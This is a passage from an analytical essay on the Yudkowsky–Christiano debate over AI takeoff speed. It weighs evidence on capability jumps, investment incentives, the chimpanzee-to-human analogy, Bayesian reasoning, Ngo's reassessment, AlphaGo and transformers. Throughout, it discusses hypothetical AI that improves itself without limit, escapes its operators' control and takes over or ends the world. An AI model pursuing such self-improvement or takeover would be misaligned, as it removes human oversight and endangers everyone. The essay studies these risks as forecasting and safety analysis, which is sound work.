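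AI developers also don't release a model at every point along the curve. In the comments under the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, Edouard Harris noted that developers increase the size of their models in discrete jumps, so a single new model can land halfway up a steep part of the curve. He thought this had happened with arithmetic in GPT-3. In the twenty-step example, a developer who goes straight from 80 to 95 percent reliability per step gives users an AI that succeeds 1 percent of the time, then one that succeeds 36 percent of the time.

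Another commenter, RomanS, described early results from BIG-bench, a set of about 200 varied text tasks assembled for a joint Google and OpenAI project. As models grew from 10 million to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average score rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of model size. Beyond that size it rose much faster, and scores on some tasks went from near zero to almost human. This looks like good evidence for jumps, but a second reader suggested that contributors might have favored tasks that small models couldn't do and large ones were starting to manage. If progress on each task follows an S-shaped curve, this selection would make the average bend upward at about that size. RomanS agreed that this could explain the result.

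The commenters also argued about whether the smooth measurements are the ones that matter. Matthew Barnett plotted language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of the trend. Gwern, a writer who follows AI closely, replied that GPT-3 was important for its new abilities, which had nothing to do with the score, and challenged Barnett to name anyone who had predicted those abilities from the trend. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. He expected people to be able to find smooth trend lines even as the world ended, but said they could use them to predict the important thresholds only if they had already watched the same process on a few other planets. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast the things people pay for, such as the jobs AI does and the money it earns, and that Yudkowsky had offered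 no better measure.

### Doing the same thing more slowly

Yudkowsky thought it quite likely that the system that ends the world would have no precursor that contained 90 percent of its technology and had earned a trillion dollars, and he asked whether Christiano's view ruled this out. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shared technology. He claimed that whatever the world-ending system does, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". If it can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to take off.

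This answers the objection about nineteen insights, because a precursor no longer has to resemble the later system on the inside, as long as it does the same job less well. By that standard, even Bitcoin had a precursor in e-gold, an online currency that regulators blocked. E-gold shared little of Bitcoin's design, but people used it to send money over the internet.

Nuclear weapons also look a little less exceptional on this version of the claim. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, if the United States had dropped every nuclear weapon it produced during the Second World War, the cost per death would have been similar to that of ordinary firebombing, even including the Manhattan Project. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper. So the first atomic bombs did practically the same thing as an existing method at a similar price,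 though they were much easier to deliver, an advantage that cost per death doesn't measure.

"Practically the same thing" is broad enough to describe what horses did before cars and what mail-order catalogs did before Amazon. Yudkowsky's complaint about the first step applies here too, since anyone who looks hard enough can find a predecessor. To make the claim informative, Christiano has to say how much slower the earlier system was and how much sooner it arrived. He does so in his example, where the earlier system needs a month instead of a day and exists years before the faster one.

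But Yudkowsky disputes these numbers, and Christiano's restatement gives no reason to accept them. The reaction in a pile just short of the critical point dies out, so that pile is not a slow version of a critical one. The reaction does grow slowly in a pile just past the critical point, so in that sense a slow version exists, but how long it stays slow depends on how quickly the operators pull out the control rods. If AI has a similar threshold, Christiano needs a further reason to think that developers would take years to get from the slow version to the fast one.

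An AI that takes a month to reach overwhelming power is still far too fast for the slow takeoff Christiano predicts, because it leaves no time for world output to complete a four-year doubling. He therefore has to extend the series back to a system that would need a year and another that would need ten. The gaps between their arrivals then have to be much longer, because slower systems need longer head starts. If the one-year system appears two years after the ten-year system, it finishes three years into the process, when the ten-year system still has seven years to go. The ten-year system might have started to change the economy by then, but it would not have had time to transform it.

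Christiano's restatement therefore fixes a weakness in the original argument, the inference from similar technology to similar ability. But it does not show that the slow version would come years before the fast one.

Yudkowsky responded by asking how typical the final system had to be. He took Christiano to mean that it must be a plain, central example of the technology already earning trillions of dollars, rather than something from an unusual part of the field where one group could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano agreed, though he wanted to make "plain" more precise. He then proposed a way to test their disagreement, reasoning that if the world can end suddenly, products that earn $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly.

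In the comments, Christiano said he wouldn't find it strange if an industry spent $1 billion a year on a technology and then went from no profit to $1 billion a year. He would find it crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then bring in $100 billion a year, let alone spend $100 million and take over the world. During the live discussion he had put this more generally, saying that research should rarely produce something worth far more than it cost. He allowed for a tenfold return in a case picked out because it went well.

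Yudkowsky can accept this prediction and keep most of his view, because he expects regulation to keep most sudden abilities from earning sudden income. A long period without surprise $100 billion products should therefore do little to change his mind, though it should be evidence against the view that both sudden abilities and quick profits are coming.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano's best reason for expecting advance notice is that people want to make money. In the essay's "Train vs. test" section, he supposes that someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because it would have brought them six months of absurd profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, and earlier, on an AI that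 gave it a fairly large military advantage, which it could have used to take the property of whoever was developing the more powerful AI.

If the reasoning is sound, it also applies to the earlier AI. Someone should have paid $X/4 a year before the final system, $X/8 eighteen months before, and so on. If X is $64 billion, someone should have paid $1 billion three years before the final system. An AI worth a hundred times its cost should therefore be rare, because someone would have profited by building a cheaper version sooner.

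The earlier AI might be much more than "slightly" worse, because its developers have older chips and methods as well as half the money. If the cost of training an AI of a given ability halves every year, for example, the $X system would have cost about 1.41 times as much six months earlier, so $X/2 would have covered only about 35 percent of the cost. If costs fall tenfold a year, it would have covered about 16 percent. Christiano's argument therefore requires that an AI trained on about a third or a sixth of the necessary budget be good enough to transform the world. That could well be true, but it depends on how quickly ability falls as the budget shrinks.

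Yudkowsky replied that the argument makes "a kind of sense" only if one assumes both that people can align the AI and that Christiano has already refuted runaway self-improvement and every kind of threshold. One threshold he had in mind is the point where an AI's gains start to compound, as human knowledge did after people invented writing and science.

Yudkowsky is right that a threshold would break the argument. Suppose an AI needs 80 percent of the final system's budget before its gains compound, and anything cheaper is just an excellent translator. Then six months earlier, half that budget would have bought only a translator, however eager the investors were. With competition, someone would probably pay to cross the threshold as soon as they could afford to, so the first AI beyond it would probably be only just beyond it. But the jump in capability would still be as abrupt, and would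 only come sooner.

Christiano argued against such thresholds earlier in the essay, so he isn't simply assuming his conclusion. But a reader who found those sections unconvincing has little reason to accept the investment argument. The argument also assumes that investors will recognize the right approach before it has paid off, which Yudkowsky disputed in his afterthought the next day.

On alignment, Yudkowsky argues that nobody would collect six months of absurd profits from an AI they can't control. He thinks an AI intelligent enough to transform the world quickly, against bureaucratic resistance, would be dangerous in the same way as one intelligent enough to take it over. Either AI would improve itself without limit if its operators let it run for longer, and they are relying on having "politely asked it not to". Sensible developers would therefore hold back until they could use their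 AI to stop others from ending the world. If they needed much more than six months to reach that point, someone else would build an AI that improved itself without limit.

Christiano's argument requires developers to have some control over their AI, since few people will pay for an AI that works against them, but they don't need a general solution to alignment. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in 2021 without one, and a customer who wants marketing copy can tolerate a fair amount of misbehavior.

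If the $X/2 system turns out to be uncontrollable, it ends the world six months earlier, and the same question arises about the $X/4 system before it. One system in this series is the strongest AI that people can still control. Whether takeoff is slow depends on how much that AI and its predecessors can do for the economy, and for how many years. Yudkowsky assumes that AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough to transform the economy. That assumption needs as much support as Christiano's assumption that the profits come first.

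Yudkowsky made a similar objection to the military version. He thought it presupposed that everyone could easily align the most powerful AI they could build, and that nobody would have the kind of technical lead that DeepMind had in 2021. In his own scenario, the decisive AI improves itself and invents microscopic factories, and the AI of six months earlier has not done 95 percent of this. For comparison, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive, that a two-year lead probably would not, and that other technologies would need a much longer lead. The estimate is tentative, and the essay calls for a better-informed one. But if it is roughly right, Yudkowsky's scenario requires a six-month lead in AI to give a larger advantage than a two-year lead in nuclear weapons would have.

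Yudkowsky did imagine one product that might earn a lot of money shortly before the end of the world, a superhuman universal translator sold for six months in a market that regulators leave alone. He said that many people would pay for it, but that it wouldn't double world output and everyone would still die.

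## Humans, chimpanzees and whether smooth progress is the default

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to gradual progress is the human species. Christiano considers it the best argument for a fast takeoff, though he thinks the analogy to AI is weak.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response to the essay, gives the usual form of the argument. Humans descend from apes that were no more capable than chimpanzees. In a geologically short time, they developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. If a small biological change had such an enormous effect, a small change to an AI might have one too.

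The biological change from chimpanzees to humans looks small. Christiano puts the human brain at about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. He says that if evolution had been selecting mainly for skill with technology, this would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and adding a little fine-tuning could make it radically more capable. That would undermine his case for continuous change. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

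The second step took about seven million years. Alexander notes intermediate stages such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but not mathematics. He then scales the seven million years to the history of AI, though he admits the comparison is very forced. Seven million years is 1.4 percent of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 percent of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy. If human-level AI followed it within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

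### Christiano's answer

Christiano argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless "because they aren't optimized to be useful". Natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and a chimpanzee's daily life depends little on the abilities that made humans so powerful. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology or culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once those abilities began to help individuals reproduce, evolution could improve them quickly.

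He gives two reasons why evolution might neglect something so valuable. It can't look ahead to the skills that will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, while the largest benefits of intelligence go to groups. An individual gains very little by passing knowledge on to the next generation.

Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. But a jump like that can happen only if the chief executive has spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money. AI companies care about usefulness from the start, so they should find such improvements early and add them one at a time.

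Christiano concludes from this that, in general, optimization steadily improves its target, while everything else may change abruptly. He says that features of human technology that nobody is optimizing change rapidly all the time. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore be nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would have shaped it to be useful. In 2018 he thought such an AI would almost certainly have been powerful enough to let its owner take over the world as it was then.

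One reader of Christiano's essay replied that the mathematician John von Neumann was far better at creating technology than a person of average intelligence, though his brain was about the same size. Christiano said that his answer still applied, but a little more weakly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

He then estimated the size of the gap by comparing it to running. In one half-marathon, the standard deviation of the finishing times was more than 10 percent of the total time. Four standard deviations, his rough figure for the distance from an ordinary person to von Neumann, would mean running about 50 percent faster. Christiano looked up how long it had taken to raise the land speed record by 50 percent, several times over, and got about eight years. If information technology improves ten times faster than industry, AI would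 go from ordinary to von Neumann in less than ten months. He had expected the record to take longer, and he joked that the analogy no longer seemed very good now that it seemed to undermine his point. The analogy is loose anyway, because the people who enter a half-marathon aren't a random sample. But it shows that steady progress could cross the human range quickly, so Christiano's argument depends on AI becoming valuable well before it reaches that range.

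### Yudkowsky's rejoinder

Yudkowsky argues instead that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors ever practiced. Natural selection couldn't have bred a specialist for each of these fields before nuclear plants existed. Humans built the plants with brains that evolution had selected for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. They also needed some new ways of thinking, but these could develop much faster than genes change because they required no new brain.

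Yudkowsky's main inference doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained access to so many fields at once, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee must be enough to provide that access. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he describes this as a place in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Such places exist whether a blind process or engineers are searching for them.

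Yudkowsky therefore calls Christiano's answer an argument from ignorance, because Christiano goes from saying that progress might be smooth, since conditions will be different this time, to expecting that it will be. Yudkowsky wants him to explain, as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* tried to, how effort turned into ability during human evolution and how that relationship would change when people build AI.

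Yudkowsky conceded part of Christiano's point. He agreed that people should expect at least a somewhat different curve when engineers aim for generality, since evolution wasn't trying to make either species general. He also said that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps that each reduce its errors a little, may follow a smoother path than evolution did. He thought this let a network memorize shallow patterns from far more data than an animal could take in, which made it broadly but shallowly competent. In 2021 he considered both GPT-3 and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, less deeply general than a chimpanzee. His concession applied to systems like GPT-3, which consist of one large stack of similar layers, but not to MuZero. In either case, he saw no reason to assume that shallow AI would transform the economy before someone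 found the deeper kind.

Christiano can accept that small changes sometimes have very large results. He writes that nobody should be surprised if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at science or culture. The two men disagree about whether AI developers will ever have a system that, like the chimpanzee, lacks only the piece that would make it powerful. They won't if they can recognize each useful piece and add it as soon as it becomes available, but they might if a piece is hard to recognize or does nothing until all the others are in place.

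In a later dialogue that autumn, Yudkowsky illustrated how intelligent investors could miss such a piece. He imagined evolution run by people who could plan ahead and copy their competitors, in a market that rewarded speed. They would have invested in cheetahs and envied falcons. Nobody would have invested in early humans, who became faster than cheetahs only very late, once they could build vehicles. These investors would overlook humans even though they were optimizing for usefulness, as Christiano says AI developers will.

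Christiano answered that the example leaves out the work he cares about most, which is helping people design robots or AI. He expected even mediocre AI to be very valuable for this, without having to be a better robot itself, whereas an early human couldn't help natural selection design a better cheetah. He also doubted that intelligence had brought so little benefit early on. He thought an elephant with a human brain would, after some practice, defeat ordinary elephants without using tools. Yudkowsky found this view strange and wondered whether it was one of their central disagreements.

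The cheetah example answers Christiano better than the chimpanzee one does, because it applies even if investors want a useful product, as he assumes. Wanting one isn't enough if the right approach looks worthless for a long time. Christiano's reply works well for AI that can do part of a person's job, but not for AI that is useless to everyone, including researchers, until it is nearly complete.

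### How much the chimpanzee evidence can count

Christiano also argues, in one sentence, that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the leap between chimpanzees and humans. The prior probability is how likely the story seemed before taking the leap into account.

Suppose there are two possibilities. On the "jump" hypothesis, intelligence tends to leap even when people are optimizing for it. On the "smooth" hypothesis, it improves steadily under those conditions. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence:

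odds of a jump afterwards = odds before × P(leap | jump) / P(leap | smooth)

Here P(leap | jump) is the probability of seeing the chimpanzee-to-human leap if the jump hypothesis is true, and it can't be more than 1. Let *p* be the probability, if progress is smooth, that Christiano is right that evolution was selecting for something else and that this was enough to produce the leap. Then P(leap | smooth) is at least *p*, so the evidence can multiply the odds by at most 1/*p*.

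Someone who initially gives a jump a 20 percent probability has odds of 1 to 4. The evidence can raise these odds to at most 2 to 4, or 33 percent, if *p* is 0.5, and to at most 10 to 4, or 71 percent, if *p* is 0.1.

| Value of *p* | Most the odds can be multiplied by | Highest final belief, starting from 20% | Highest final belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% | 53% |
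| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% | 91% |

This calculation assumes that a leap was certain if Christiano's story is true. If a leap was less likely than that, the 20 percent belief can rise further. For example, if different selection pressures would have produced such a leap only 40 percent of the time, a *p* of 0.5 has the same effect as 0.2, and the belief can rise to 56 percent.

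Yudkowsky replied, without challenging the mathematics, that theories which make specific claims about reality and "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have" often have fairly low prior probabilities. He therefore thinks *p* is small. If he is right, Christiano's limit is correct but still allows the evidence to count for a lot.

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, so that part of Christiano's story is hardly in doubt. It is uncertain whether this explains the size of the leap, or whether a process that *was* selecting for technology would have produced a similar one. A *p* of 0.1 seems too low, since both men accept the first half of the explanation and the second half describes something familiar from other technologies, but nobody has shown that *p* is close to 1.

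Yudkowsky can't object in principle to explaining away the human example, because he does it himself. In the later dialogue, he said he often has to explain why humans turning out fairly kind doesn't mean AI will.

### Ngo's reassessment

Richard Ngo, who later asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, examined Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought it had received surprisingly little scrutiny given its influence. He focused on culture, meaning the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. He gave a 50 percent probability that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent probability that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He called the whole exercise speculative.

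Ngo considered three explanations for why other species have nothing close to human culture. He gave a 40 percent probability that advanced cultural skills aren't very useful to animals with less than human levels of memory, abstraction and social skill, 45 percent that evolution doesn't select for those skills directly in such animals, and 15 percent that the skills are too complex for such animals to acquire. Only the second explanation fits Christiano's story well. If either of the others is right, even a breeder who wanted cultured chimpanzees would make little progress until other abilities were in place, and might then make a lot at once.

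Research by Lewis and Laland suggests how the usefulness of culture could rise suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *f*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *f*) learners before someone gets it wrong, counting the one who fails. The average is 10 learners when *f* is 90 percent, 20 when it is 95 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent, so a small improvement in copying can make knowledge last much longer. One reader objected that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so different skills would become long-lasting at different times and the total usefulness of culture might rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point, but thought that accurate copying matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

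One point in favor of Christiano's explanation is that culture requires more than one participant. Speaking is useless without a listener, and the listener has to be able to trust the speaker. This makes it harder for evolution, which acts on individuals, to select for language. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, often starting among relatives, so Ngo wasn't sure why early forms of culture hadn't evolved the same way. He still found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

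Ngo is more pessimistic about his second question. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before, and he cites how the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone would have predicted large benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example. The longer an idea is overlooked, the more powerful it may be when developers find it, because they will have more computing power to use with it.

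Ngo's best objection is that people don't design the details of modern AI. They choose something they can measure, and gradient descent finds a network that does well on it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped useful skills would follow. If AGI comes about this way, its usefulness will be a side effect of training, much as technology was a side effect of human evolution. Christiano's own rule allows side effects to change abruptly. I find this more damaging than Yudkowsky's complaint about an argument from ignorance, because Ngo accepts the rule and questions whether AI development satisfies it.

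Christiano had partly anticipated this objection. He granted in his essay that such shifts often happen while a single network is being trained, but said that they don't happen to the machine learning community as a whole. Developers can compare finished systems, keep the ones that people find useful and change how they train the next ones. Ngo thought this was plausible for the past, but expected it to become harder as AIs generalize in ways that people don't understand. He added, in Christiano's favor, that an AI that is good at only part of a job can still be valuable because people can fill the gaps in its abilities, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs for survival by itself.

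After this analysis, Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader asked why, since Ngo's numbers give Christiano's answer only a 15 percent chance of being right if it requires a "yes" to both questions. Ngo replied that his argument was several levels below the original claim, and that at each level he had become less confident that he was arguing about the right thing. He added that he was ignoring most other considerations.

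Other readers pointed out that answering "yes" to the first question could just as well support Yudkowsky, who says that simple changes can have enormous effects. Ngo explained that he was asking whether other species lack culture because it had happened not to evolve, or because it isn't much use until an animal is close to human in other ways.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disliked the word "overlooked". The argument, he said, is "that evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". As an analogy, he imagined studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra to understand general relativity. He would learn the algebra much faster than a beginner, and his ability would appear to jump, but only because he hadn't been trying to learn it before. Shah would expect smooth progress in AI even if people were as bad at optimizing as evolution, as long as they kept judging AI systems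 by their usefulness.

Ngo then suggested a thought experiment in which breeders select, in each generation, the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization, until the monkeys build one. The question was whether their progress would be much smoother than that of human ancestors. Shah thought it would, while Ngo leaned slightly toward thinking it would be similar. The thought experiment isolates the uncertain half of Christiano's story, and nobody in the discussion had direct evidence of how it would turn out.

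### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky also objects to the essay as a whole, calling it "one very long filibuster" for the idea that smooth results are the default. In his view, Christiano never argues for this default directly, but takes up each counterexample separately, finds a reason why it might not apply and returns to the default. Yudkowsky suspected that readers were meant to picture a competitive manufacturing industry, where many small innovations improve the product by 10 percent a year. If Christiano had named such an industry, readers could have asked whether AI resembles it.

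Yudkowsky imagined a "mirror-universe essay" that treats fast takeoff as the default and shows that each argument for slow takeoff might fail, leaving a sudden jump possible. Its author could argue that general intelligence has appeared on Earth only once and then quickly took over the planet. The author could add that economic history might not apply, because it is mostly about tools that need people to operate them, and that investors might miss this opportunity, as they often miss good ones.

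The complaint is only partly fair. Christiano does have a positive argument, that a slightly worse AI comes first, but he gives little historical evidence for it in the essay. In the comments on a later dialogue in the series, the forecaster Nuño Sempere said he had looked through the histories of 50 technologies and found a plausible big discontinuity in 24 percent of them. His list included aviation, radar, aluminum and printing, though he later marked his explanation of the printing case as probably wrong. Shah thought 24 percent was reasonable for a big jump at *some* point in a technology's history, but he put the chance of one in AI around human level far lower, below 5 percent before allowing for errors in his own reasoning. Smooth progress seems to be more common, but exceptions are frequent enough that a good argument about AI in particular could outweigh the general pattern.

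Alexander calls such exchanges "reference class tennis". One player compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and predicts slow progress, and the other compares it to the nuclear bomb and predicts fast progress. A player could also pick a superficial resemblance and say that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. Christiano convinced Alexander not to put much weight on chimpanzees, and Alexander noted that Yudkowsky kept using this analogy while calling for fewer analogies. I think Christiano is right that the leap from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about how AI will develop, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's narrower claim that some designs improve greatly with small changes.

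Yudkowsky also complained that nobody had given him a concrete picture of a slow takeoff. He wanted to know what kind of AI could double the world economy over four years without being general enough to improve itself, and why nobody would build something better during those years. He supplied one scenario himself, in which a company uses a GPT-like system on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more housing. These changes double world output while researchers are still working on AGI.

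Asking for an example was reasonable, because hidden assumptions are easier to spot in a specific story. Christiano gave more specifics when they talked later that night, describing coding assistants that start out "crappy" and gradually improve, along with huge investment in chips and factories. But adding detail doesn't make a scenario more likely, since each detail could turn out differently, in Yudkowsky's stories as well as Christiano's.

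In the essay's last section, "The weight of evidence", Christiano considers whether the arguments for fast takeoff might be convincing together even if none is convincing alone. He answers that each is consistent with continuous change and "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth", so none undermines his view.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the hypothesis of hyperbolic growth, which goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. The hypothesis is that the economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size from at least the beginning of farming until the 20th century. Each doubling on a hyperbolic curve takes half as long as the one before, whereas doublings on an exponential curve all take the same time. A doubling in 8 years is therefore followed by doublings in 4 years, 2 years and 1 year, and growth becomes explosive without any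 break in the curve. The four-year doubling ends two years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the curve passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

Hyperbolic growth shows that dramatic acceleration doesn't require a jump. But hyperbolic growth is a poor default for the present, because the hypothesis covers only the period up to the 20th century. Growth has been roughly steady since the mid-1990s, so Christiano also has to explain why it will start to accelerate.

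Alexander defends Christiano's default with a different analogy. Travelers who have crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau need more evidence to believe that a huge cliff lies just out of sight than that the slope continues. Even if they had passed three cliffs along the way, they would need good evidence for one bigger than any they had seen. Alexander applies this to AI's contribution to research, where the comparison is reasonable. It works less well for world output, because Christiano expects that slope to become much steeper, so simply extending the past trend would contradict his forecast as well as Yudkowsky's.

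The weight-of-evidence argument also has a logical gap. Evidence can be consistent with smooth progress and still favor a jump, if it is more likely when jumps happen. Suppose each of the essay's nine arguments multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by 1.3, a factor few people would find convincing on its own. If the arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 10.6, which raises a 20 percent probability to 73 percent. If each multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the probability rises to 37 percent. Christiano is right that the odds stay the same if every factor is exactly 1, but he would have to show that each argument is no more likely to hold in a world with jumps than in one without them.

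The arguments for fast takeoff about a secret ingredient, universality and sudden understanding aren't independent, because all three draw on the example of humans and chimpanzees. Treating them as separate evidence would count that example several times, so anyone assessing the overall case has to separate what each argument contributes.

Both men need to show more than they did. Christiano has to explain why AI developers will notice and use each improvement early enough that no large, unused advantage builds up. Yudkowsky has to show that developers will reach one of his small changes that have very large results before weaker AI has had time to transform the economy. The mirror-universe essay supports his claim that we shouldn't assume smoothness, but it gives no better reason to assume a jump. Yudkowsky came closer to this position the next day, when he said he was willing to discuss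 a world in which many competing companies build AGI through small, profitable steps, but would not have this premise "thrust upon us as a default".

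## The claim that no single insight will be decisive

The chimpanzee example left open whether AI developers could overlook one small change with enormous results. Christiano discusses that possibility in four short sections of his essay, on AGI as a side effect, the "secret sauce", universality thresholds and sudden understanding. He doubts it mainly because, where people are already spending a lot of money, he expects them to have made the easy improvements.

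### AGI as a side effect

The first of the four arguments applies the chimpanzee story to AI research. Evolution wasn't selecting for technology, so technology could arrive abruptly. Similarly, researchers working on narrow products, such as translation or game-playing software, might stumble on general intelligence. Nobody would have been trying to improve it, so there would be no reason for it to improve steadily.

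Christiano argues that people will see AGI coming and invest heavily in it. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, because he never held the view Christiano is arguing against. In the log of their discussion, he writes that this section of the essay mostly makes him shrug. He expects an explicit AGI project to end the world, since building an AGI on purpose should be easier than building one by accident.

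He adds that the project will probably be a research prototype. Turning a prototype into a product takes a long time, so he expects prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on the market. He thinks the project's builders will have customers in mind, and their breakthrough will seem to have obvious commercial uses, at about the time "all hell starts to break loose". Heavy investment in AGI therefore does not guarantee that a weaker version will reach customers first. It also does not answer Ngo's objection that a network's usefulness may be a side effect of its training, even when its developers are aiming for AGI.

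### The secret sauce

On the secret-sauce view, general intelligence requires some number of key ideas, and an AI that lacks the last one stays weak however much computing power it has. When somebody finds that idea, the AI can suddenly use all of its computing power.

Christiano replies that single decisive insights have not been common in the history of technology. He sees no reason to expect one for AGI more than for other inventions, unless one of the other arguments for fast takeoff is right. He considers earlier AI applications the closest comparison and thinks they depended relatively little on key insights. He asks believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

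One reader suggested that the missing idea could be an algorithm whose number of steps grows far more slowly as the problem gets larger. For example, sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about half a trillion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. If AI researchers were still using a slow algorithm for some crucial step, whoever found a fast one would leap ahead. Christiano said he knew of no economically important case of this. If such cases were common, he would probably change his view a lot, and even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The only example the reader could offer came from unpublished research in a niche field. The reader thought that such leaps were rare in problems many people care about but not so rare in problems few people work on.

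That pattern follows from Christiano's economic argument. In the live discussion, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that doesn't work at all until somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique for keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range during training. Christiano agreed that this will happen to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best system in a field, because the teams at the front "have picked the low hanging fruit".

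An invented example shows how much earlier spending could matter. Suppose that each tenfold increase in total spending on a problem brings the same amount of improvement. A laboratory that puts $50 million into a field where a single programmer has spent $500,000 raises the total about a hundredfold and gets two of these improvements at once. If it puts the same $50 million into a field where $10 billion has already been spent, it raises the total by half a percent, and its gain is roughly 900 times smaller. Christiano said his view would come closer to Yudkowsky's if people had spent $100 billion on research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

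### AlphaGo and the size of the field

AlphaGo is Yudkowsky's favorite recent example of a broken trend. Christiano attributed the jump to the lead in Go passing from an individual programmer, who had done most of the work on the strong earlier program Zen, to a large laboratory. Even with that change, he thought the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress. He proposed to check this by plotting Elo, a rating of players' skill, against time or research spending. He guessed that the result would look "completely fine", but admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened.

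A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought this defense showed why Christiano's approach was useless, because in hindsight somebody can always find some measure, group and period that give a straight line. The commenter was willing to believe that Elo rose smoothly inside DeepMind's London office between 2014 and 2018, but those are four years out of 54 in the history of computer Go, and progress looked abrupt to everyone outside the team.

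That is a good reason to distrust a trend line drawn after the event. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's rule about spending, because anyone could have applied that rule in 2014. An observer who knew that individuals led the field and that a Google-owned laboratory was entering it had grounds to expect a jump.

The rule is much harder to apply when people disagree about what the field is. Yudkowsky compares the Wright brothers' Flyer with everything people were then spending on machines for travel, the first atomic pile and bomb with all military research, and AlphaGo with the billions that companies were investing in better software. In each case the wider field had plenty of money, but the breakthrough came from a part of it that had received little. DeepMind had a team of about 15 people with access to Google's own AI chips. By Yudkowsky's account, several small groups were also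 building game-playing programs, but no other team of that size was trying to build a system like AlphaGo.

Powered flight and Go fit Christiano's rule if the fields are defined narrowly, since few people had spent much on either, but they break it if the fields are defined broadly. In the invented example, $50 million achieves a great deal if the right approach is in an area where others have spent $500,000, even though the surrounding industry has spent $10 billion. So Christiano's economic argument rules out a giant leap only if the money has gone into the part of AI research that turns out to matter.

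Christiano thought the leap was unlikely to come from an obscure area, because that would require a technology that helped with general problem solving but not with the things people already do with machine learning. He doubted such a technology existed "since it's all the same stuff". Yudkowsky later said that the decisive technology might begin without any big jump on existing tasks. It might instead work on tasks that were not yet popular, and improve much faster there.

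AlphaFold 2 is a different kind of example because Yudkowsky attributes its success to many ideas rather than one. He says it shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold. He thinks the ideas DeepMind combined probably had precedents scattered around the field, but he suspects that only DeepMind knew how to put together something so complicated without an existing system to copy. If he is right, the case shows that one organization can be far ahead of the others, which matters for who controls powerful AI. But it gives little support to the claim that a single missing insight is decisive.

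Yudkowsky's example closest to modern AI is the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano had asked him whether graphs of AI performance against model size would look unusual once AI reached what Yudkowsky calls the core of generality, a compact mechanism of thought that works across very many domains. Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers had made such graphs jump. Christiano thought they didn't jump much, though he had only one good graph in mind. He said transformers had helped significantly with the tasks of the day, but the gain was not huge compared with what researchers were getting from larger models.

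Christiano added that transformers arrived before people began testing AI on the tasks where transformers help a lot. This supports Yudkowsky's position more than Christiano seems to have noticed. If researchers start to measure an ability only after the invention that makes it possible, no existing graph could have shown the jump in that ability.

### Universality and sudden understanding

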